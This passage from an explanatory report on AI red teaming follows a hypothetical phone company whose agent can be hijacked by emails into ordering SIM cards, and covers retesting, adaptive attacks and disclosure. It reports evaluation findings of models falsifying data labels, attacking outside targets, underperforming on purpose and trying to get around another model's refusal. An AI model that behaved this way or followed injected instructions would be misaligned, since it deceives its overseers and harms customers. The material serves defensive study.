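The method can also mean paying twice for the same discovery. Owners normally avoid this by giving outsiders the list of known flaws and telling them to look elsewhere, but that makes the overlap meaningless. Tarn could compromise by keeping the teams apart for the first week, comparing their lists, and then sharing everything.

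### Results go out of date

All these figures describe the system as it was when testers attacked it. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a later version may have lost some of the risks that testers found and gained others that nobody has assessed. OpenAI published its card for Astra on 3 September 2026. By the end of the month it had corrected some health scores after finding a faulty configuration, updated several of its alignment tests, and announced "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Attackers have more chances to put hostile material in front of an always-on agent than in front of a chat product, so an earlier test of the chat product would be a weak guide to the agent's safety.

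The tests change too. One measures how often a model tries to get around a second model's refusal to approve an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs on the original version and 7.3% on the updated one. The difference could be due to the change in the test, a later version of the model, or chance, so a buyer should compare two models only on the same version of a test.

A system can also become less safe while its owner changes nothing, because attackers learn. A test in January 2026 couldn't have accounted for a technique that UK AISI announced in February. Tarn should ask the testers to list the events that would make their results unreliable, such as a new version of the rented model, a higher refund limit, another connector or a newly published type of attack. A fixed expiry date is simpler but less useful, since the developer could replace the model the day after the test.

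### When the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it otherwise would. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. In 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

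Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra but concluded that, with so much awareness of being tested and so little time, they weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained what harm the false labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. The formula for null results would put the upper bound on that rate at about 0.015%. But the bound assumes that the model behaves the same way in ordinary use, and more runs of the same test can't show whether it does.

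Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. UK AISI put Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets that weren't part of the task. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how far that influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that the environment was simulated, the result exaggerates the danger. That would be only partly reassuring, because models from other developers have wrongly decided that part of a real environment was simulated and then done things they weren't allowed to do.

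OpenAI tried to make its own test harder to recognise by using simulated tools to replay more than 54,000 real tasks from its staff's coding work. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of these, and its rate of serious misbehaviour was about half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was still lower when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had said it suspected a test. The check is sensible but can't remove cases in which a model suspected a test without writing it down. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and that, when told to, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its earlier tests for models that deliberately underperformed without being told to and found none, although its monitor might have missed some.

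For an ordinary product, a buyer can reduce the problem by making the test look like daily business. Tarn's 500 made-up customers should have untidy account histories and write the way real customers do. The testers can then compare how the agent behaves in the copy with how it behaves during the two days on the live service. If it refuses suspicious requests far more often in the copy, Tarn should trust the live results more.

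### When the model knows more than the testers

Ahmad and colleagues predicted in 2024 that as models improved, people would need more knowledge to judge how risky the models' answers were. This has happened in some fields. On one set of questions about laboratory mistakes, OpenAI's threshold is 36.4%, the score of a human expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 48.4%. UK AISI reports that models now outperform people with biology doctorates by up to 60% on its open-ended questions.

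A tester who knows less than the model may mistake a fluent but wrong answer for dangerous advice, or dismiss a correct one because it is unfamiliar. The second error is worse because it can turn a serious finding into a null result. The best remedy is to test whether the answer works instead of relying on opinion. This is fairly easy in computer security, where an exploit either works or doesn't, but in biology it may take weeks in a laboratory. UK AISI confirmed that some of the models' experimental protocols were feasible by having them tried in a laboratory, but checking every answer this way would be too slow and expensive. When nobody can check an answer, the report should list it as one the testers couldn't judge, not as safe.

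### Is red teaming security theatre?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case against trusting such results in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* They reviewed industry exercises and research papers and found that these differed in what they tested, who did the testing and what decisions the results informed, and that their purpose was often vague. They accepted that companies might use red teaming well in private, but argued that treating it as a cure for every risk verged on security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them.

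Companies and testers have since addressed some of this criticism. In its account of Astra, OpenAI describes the testers' access and its criteria for a serious jailbreak, and discloses that its own searches found new jailbreaks. FAR.AI attacks several companies' models under the same conditions and ranks them, so a company has something to lose from a bad result. UK AISI's hours and minutes are easier to compare than a statement that experts tested a model thoroughly. Outside findings have also led to repairs. For example, OpenAI took one business day to fix the flaws CAISI had exploited in ChatGPT Agent.

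The criticism still applies to who decides what counts as a pass. OpenAI wrote the criteria for a serious jailbreak in Astra, and its leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, had called for outsiders to set the thresholds and for accountability over the risks that testers discover. Majumdar and colleagues found in 2025 that the field still had no agreed scope, structure or criteria, and that most testing was in English. They also argue that red teaming is only for show unless somebody tracks the findings, fixes them in order of risk and checks that the fixes cause no new problems.

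An owner can keep the test from being a formality by writing down, before it begins, which results would delay the launch. For Tarn, one such result might be a stranger getting a SIM card even once in 50 runs. If the managers would launch no matter what the testers found, the test might still lead to useful repairs later, but it would not help customers who use the agent on the first day.

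## Fixing, retesting and disclosing

Suppose Tarn's testers phone a manager about the SIM flaw nine days before launch. A stranger can still get a replacement SIM card by email until somebody fixes the agent, and the first attempt may fail.

### From report to repair

Someone at Tarn has to triage the report, deciding how urgent it is and who will deal with it. This is harder with AI systems because testers often find behaviour that the owner has no rule about. Ahmad and colleagues write that after a campaign, OpenAI checks whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, the company decides whether to write one or change what it wants the model to do. When GPT-4o imitated users' voices, OpenAI decided that the model should keep to its preset voices, and built defences and automated tests for that rule.

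Companies that take reports from the public also need a way to discard weak ones. OpenAI's (2026) public bounty for safety flaws, opened in March, accepts an agent hijacking only if the attack works at least half the time. Anthropic warned users of an older reporting programme that it could close theoretical reports written by AI. Such filters save staff from investigating flukes, but Tarn shouldn't apply OpenAI's 50% rule to its own testers' findings. The rule would exclude the SIM attack, which works only 12% of the time, even though a thief can keep sending emails until one succeeds.

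The finding then needs one named owner and a deadline. The SIM flaw involves the agent's instructions, the connector to SIM orders and a model that Tarn rents. If Tarn gives the finding to "the AI team", that team may wait for the developer to retrain the model, and Tarn can't force the developer to do so. The manager in charge of SIM orders can switch off the agent's access the same day. Tarn could therefore allow one day for this stopgap and require a lasting repair before launch.

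For the lasting repair, Tarn could filter out suspicious emails or have ordinary software refuse every SIM order until the customer enters a code sent to their current phone. The filter is quick to build, but a thief may get past it by rewording the email. The code requirement stops the order however the email is worded.

The two repairs also need different checks. If an engineer installs the filter and tries the attack ten times, there is a 28% chance that every attempt fails even if the filter does nothing. Fifty failures in a row would be strong evidence that the filter helps, but the true success rate could still be almost 6%. If a stolen number is worth £2,000 to a thief, each email would then be worth nearly £120 on average. After 300 failures, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or £20 an email, which is far more than an email costs to send. For the code, somebody can read the software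 and confirm that no order gets past it, so a few dozen runs are enough to catch a mistake.

Whoever checks a repair should also try ordinary requests, because an agent that refuses every order would pass the security test. Tarn should have someone other than the repair's author close the finding. Otherwise it has only the author's word that the repair works, much as readers of the METR and Redwood summary had only OpenAI's word. If the flaw was ever live, the owner should search old logs for signs that an attacker used it before the repair.

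### Attack, repair and attack again

OpenAI's work with UK AISI in 2025 is the best-documented example of fixing flaws during a test. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week. OpenAI also built test configurations based on UK AISI's findings, so that the next round could focus on a suspected weakness.

OpenAI then made three kinds of repair, each suited to different flaws. It changed the product's configuration where harmful material could bypass moderation, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained some of its classifiers further on their weak points. Better training would not have fixed the configuration flaws, because a classifier can't block material that never reaches it. An owner who sends every AI finding to the people who train the model will therefore try to fix some flaws in the wrong place.

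OpenAI also collected the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found against its monitoring, some by hand and some with automated tools. It used them to improve the monitoring and to measure the improvement. Retesting with known attacks is a sensible way to confirm that they have stopped working, but a good score on them is only weak evidence that the monitoring will stop new ones. UK AISI's next round was a better test, because the attackers had seen the defence and could look for ways around it.

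According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards of the full moderation system had become substantially stronger, although it could still find universal attacks near the end of testing. The repairs made attacks harder but not impossible. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a favorable conclusion, but a company that only wanted to advertise would have made a stronger claim.

Weekly rounds suit a developer that is still building its safeguards. Tarn has nine days, so it could manage perhaps two rounds on the SIM flaw. It should start the first as soon as it has a working repair, even a crude one, because the testers may need the rest of the time to show that it fails.

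### Why related attacks survive a patch

An adaptive attack is one the attacker designs or adjusts after studying the defence. A patch that blocks the original attack may do little against an adaptive one, because the attacker can keep the underlying idea and change the details the patch detects.

Government testers' results from 2025 and 2026 fit this. UK AISI kept finding universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent while OpenAI was patching it, and found them on GPT-5.6 in every round before its launch. In CAISI's hijacking test, new attacks worked far more often than standard ones. If the agent's owner had patched it against the strongest standard attack and retested with only that attack, the attack's success rate might have fallen to zero while the strongest new attack still worked most of the time.

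These results show why a retest should include attacks that the engineers haven't seen. They don't show that an ordinary criminal would get past every patch, because the testers had unusual skill and access. Tarn's testers could write 20 variants of the malicious email, give the engineers ten and keep the rest. If all ten known variants fail after the repair but four of the withheld ones still work, the engineers have made the filter recognise the examples without fixing the underlying weakness.

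The search for variants should extend beyond email. If the agent obeys hidden instructions in an email, it may also obey them in a customer's chat message or in a note attached to an account. For a similar reason, Anthropic restructured its safeguards after one government finding.

Once Tarn has the variants, it can turn them into a repeatable test. OpenAI did this after human testers found gaps in DALL-E 3's defences against misleading images, sexual content and pictures of self-harm. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the testers' prompts. A classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused each bad request or rewritten it into an acceptable one.

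Tarn could run its SIM attacks 300 times whenever the developer updates the rented model, which would usually reveal a flaw that had come back, even if the attacks succeeded only 1% of the time. The testers should add new attacks now and then, because a fixed set becomes easier to pass as engineers learn what is in it.

### When the flaw can't be removed

Many people who need a replacement SIM card have lost their phone, so they can't receive the code sent to it. If Tarn wants the agent to help them, it has to let the agent judge who is telling the truth, and somebody will sometimes fool it. Suppose the best available filter leaves each attack email with a 1% chance of succeeding.

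Reducing the agent's permissions is usually better than delaying the launch of this feature. A delay makes sense when a fix is likely soon, but nobody has a general fix for prompt injection, so Tarn could wait for years. With reduced permissions, the agent could collect the details of a lost phone and pass them to an employee, who would check the customer's identity before ordering the card. Tarn would lose some of the savings it expected from the agent, but a hijacked agent could no longer order a card by itself.

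Restricting who can use the system works when the user is the attacker. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers, which makes it harder for a criminal to get help from the model. Vetting does not stop the model from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest customer. At the 0.07% rate that OpenAI measured without its deployment safety instructions, a customer who ran 10,000 similar tasks would see about seven such cases, so vetting must be combined with limits on what the model can access. Vetting would help Tarn even less, because a thief can email the agent while pretending to be an approved customer.

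Monitoring has similar limits. If Tarn blocks an email account after five suspicious requests, a thief with one account has about a 5% chance of getting a card before the block. A thief with 50 accounts, the number in Tarn's threat model, can make 250 attempts, which raises the chance to 92%. Tarn would do better to hold each order for a day, alert the customer by another route and have its fraud team look for patterns across accounts.

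The remaining choice is to accept the risk openly. A named manager should record what the flaw is, why Tarn isn't removing it, how large the loss could be and when Tarn will review the decision. Accepting the risk may be reasonable for the refund flaw, which costs Tarn at most £100 a time and which the testers couldn't repeat as strangers. It is much harder to justify for the SIM flaw, because customers would lose the money and haven't agreed to the risk.

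### The same team or a new one

The testers who found a flaw can usually retest it quickly because they know how they reached it, which variants nearly worked and what the agent did just before it failed. Tarn paid for 60 days of work, but one tester could probably recheck the SIM flaw in two days. The contract should reserve that time. Under Tarn's terms, the testers' accounts expire and the testers must delete their transcripts after 90 days, so a late retest would require new accounts and Tarn's copies of the transcripts.

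Some evidence supports keeping the same team for longer. OpenAI and Anthropic report that continuing work with government testers goes deeper than a single evaluation before release. But neither company compares the original team with a new one on the same repaired system, so the choice depends mostly on judgement.

A returning team may check the route it used before and miss another one. If it also recommended the repair, it has a small stake in finding that the repair works. A new team would need days to learn the system but wouldn't share the first team's assumptions. It would also give Tarn another list of flaws to use in estimating how many remain, provided Tarn didn't show it the old list at first. It makes sense to have the original testers check individual repairs and to hire a new team for the next full engagement.

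After small changes, Tarn needs to run only the repeatable test. It should bring testers back when that test starts to fail or when a repair alters how the agent makes decisions. It should commission another full engagement when the developer replaces the rented model with a new generation, when the agent gains a power that attackers would want to use, or when an attacker or uninvited researcher finds a serious attack route that the last team missed. The last case is easy to overlook because Tarn can fix that one flaw and assume that the rest of the old report still holds.

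Developers already move testing to new models in this way. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biological jailbreaks into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. It planned to drop GPT-5.5 from the programme on 27 July, after which researchers would attack only GPT-5.6. But anyone who finds a new jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after that date has less reason to report it, even if customers still use that model.

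### Reports from people nobody hired

Some of the most useful reports come from people who have no contract with the system's owner and may have broken the owner's rules to find the flaw. An artist who studied the image generator Midjourney found that it would reproduce copyrighted material, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses his case to argue that AI companies discourage research that would benefit their users. Longpre and colleagues also knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

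The companies' terms of service generally prohibited users from getting around safeguards, and so prohibited most independent red teaming. In the US, a company could also sue researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for using a system in a way it hadn't authorised, or under copyright law for bypassing a technical protection. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

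Longpre and colleagues report that this uncertainty leads researchers to choose less controversial subjects, share findings only with close contacts, or study models with downloadable weights, where nobody can suspend their account. The evidence comes from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues, most of whom had gone ahead with such work. It can't show how many others gave up, though they would be the most affected.

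Researchers have asked companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to penalise those researchers' accounts, with an appeals process for mistakes. The rules would include reporting flaws promptly, leaving other people's data alone and keeping the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under this arrangement, called coordinated disclosure, the finder and the owner agree when to publish so that the owner has time to fix the flaw.

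Criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on conduct, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it. That works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine the conduct afterwards, but less well for account bans. A company that waits to see whether a stranger reports a biological jailbreak may already have given that person dangerous help. Longpre and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest having universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance, which would help a doctoral student more than a hobbyist.

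Companies have made some progress towards protecting researchers. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal. But in February 2025, Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The bounty platform HackerOne (2026) has since written a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim. It covers only systems the company owns or controls.

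HackerOne wrote its framework for good-faith AI research partly because the US Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers may leave out some AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A company's promise not to sue can't fully close that gap, because prosecutors can still bring charges.

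In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues criticised that condition in 2024. Researchers who want to attack safeguards can also apply to private bounties such as Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which gives participants free access to a model with the safeguards currently used on Anthropic's most advanced model.

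| Programme | What it accepts | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's disclosure policy | Technical flaws in its websites and other systems | Excludes adversarial testing of models, though Anthropic welcomes jailbreak reports through another channel |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological information, for up to $35,000 | Accepted applicants only, who may not disclose even a repaired jailbreak without consent |
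| OpenAI's safety bounty | Agent hijacking and other abuse that could cause real harm | Excludes jailbreaks |
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks, for up to $50,000 | Accepted applicants only, under a confidentiality agreement |

A researcher who finds a jailbreak by accident can therefore report it, but is much less certain of being allowed to look for one. The confidentiality terms may also slow repairs at other companies. Anthropic tells people who report ordinary technical flaws that they are free to report similar flaws to other companies, but participants in its jailbreak bounty need express consent to disclose what they find outside the programme. An attack that works on one model can also work on others, so someone who breaks Claude and suspects that a rival's model has the same weakness may have to ask Anthropic before warning the rival.

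### One report, many recipients

Even a researcher with permission may not know where to send a report. Longpre and colleagues, who propose a reporting system called FLARE-AI, surveyed 12 existing systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model version and whether the reporter used the model through a website, an API or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name.

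The researchers built FLARE-AI with comments from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, an approach based partly on a 2025 paper that Longpre also led. Someone reporting a flaw first says whether it has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the system directs the person to the proper authorities and doesn't take the report, because even sending the evidence might be a crime. Otherwise, it requires as few as six answers and can send one report to several developers, government agencies and databases.

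This would help most with a flaw that affects many products. If Tarn's SIM attack works because of a weakness in the rented model, the developer's other customers may be exposed too, and Tarn's repair won't protect them. The testers could warn the developer and the other companies together. We don't yet know whether FLARE-AI would make repairs faster. Security researchers helped improve the form by using early versions to report real flaws they had already found, but the project hasn't yet measured reporting rates or how long recipients take to respond.

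Sending a report more widely also gives more people a chance to leak it. If each of 20 recipients had an independent 1% chance of leaking a working attack, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. A shared database of unrepaired flaws would also be an attractive target. FLARE-AI reduces that danger by keeping no central store of reports and letting reporters choose the recipients. Reporters can reduce it further by sending the full attack only to companies that can repair the flaw, and a short description to the other recipients.

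Ahmad and colleagues also worry about leaks and warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse. That is a good reason to withhold working attacks, but a weaker one to keep a repaired flaw secret forever. As with Rescorla's objection, much depends on how many systems remain vulnerable after publication. If Tarn has closed the SIM route on its own servers, it can describe the type of flaw and the repair with little danger to its customers. If other phone companies use the same model and haven't repaired theirs, Tarn should warn them privately and agree on a date before it publishes anything.
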